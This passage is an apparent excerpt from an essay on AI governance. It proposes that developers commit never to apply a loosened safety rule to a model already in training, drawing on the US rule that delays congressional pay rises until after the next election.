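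The most useful safeguard might be a delay that applies only to changes that loosen a rule. Under the American constitution, a pay rise for members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate benefit. A developer could similarly promise that a looser safety rule will never apply to a model already in training. Its staff could still correct a bad rule for later models, but they would have little reason to loosen one just so the next model could launch. The company could repeal this promise too, but it would have to do so in public while a particular model was awaiting release.
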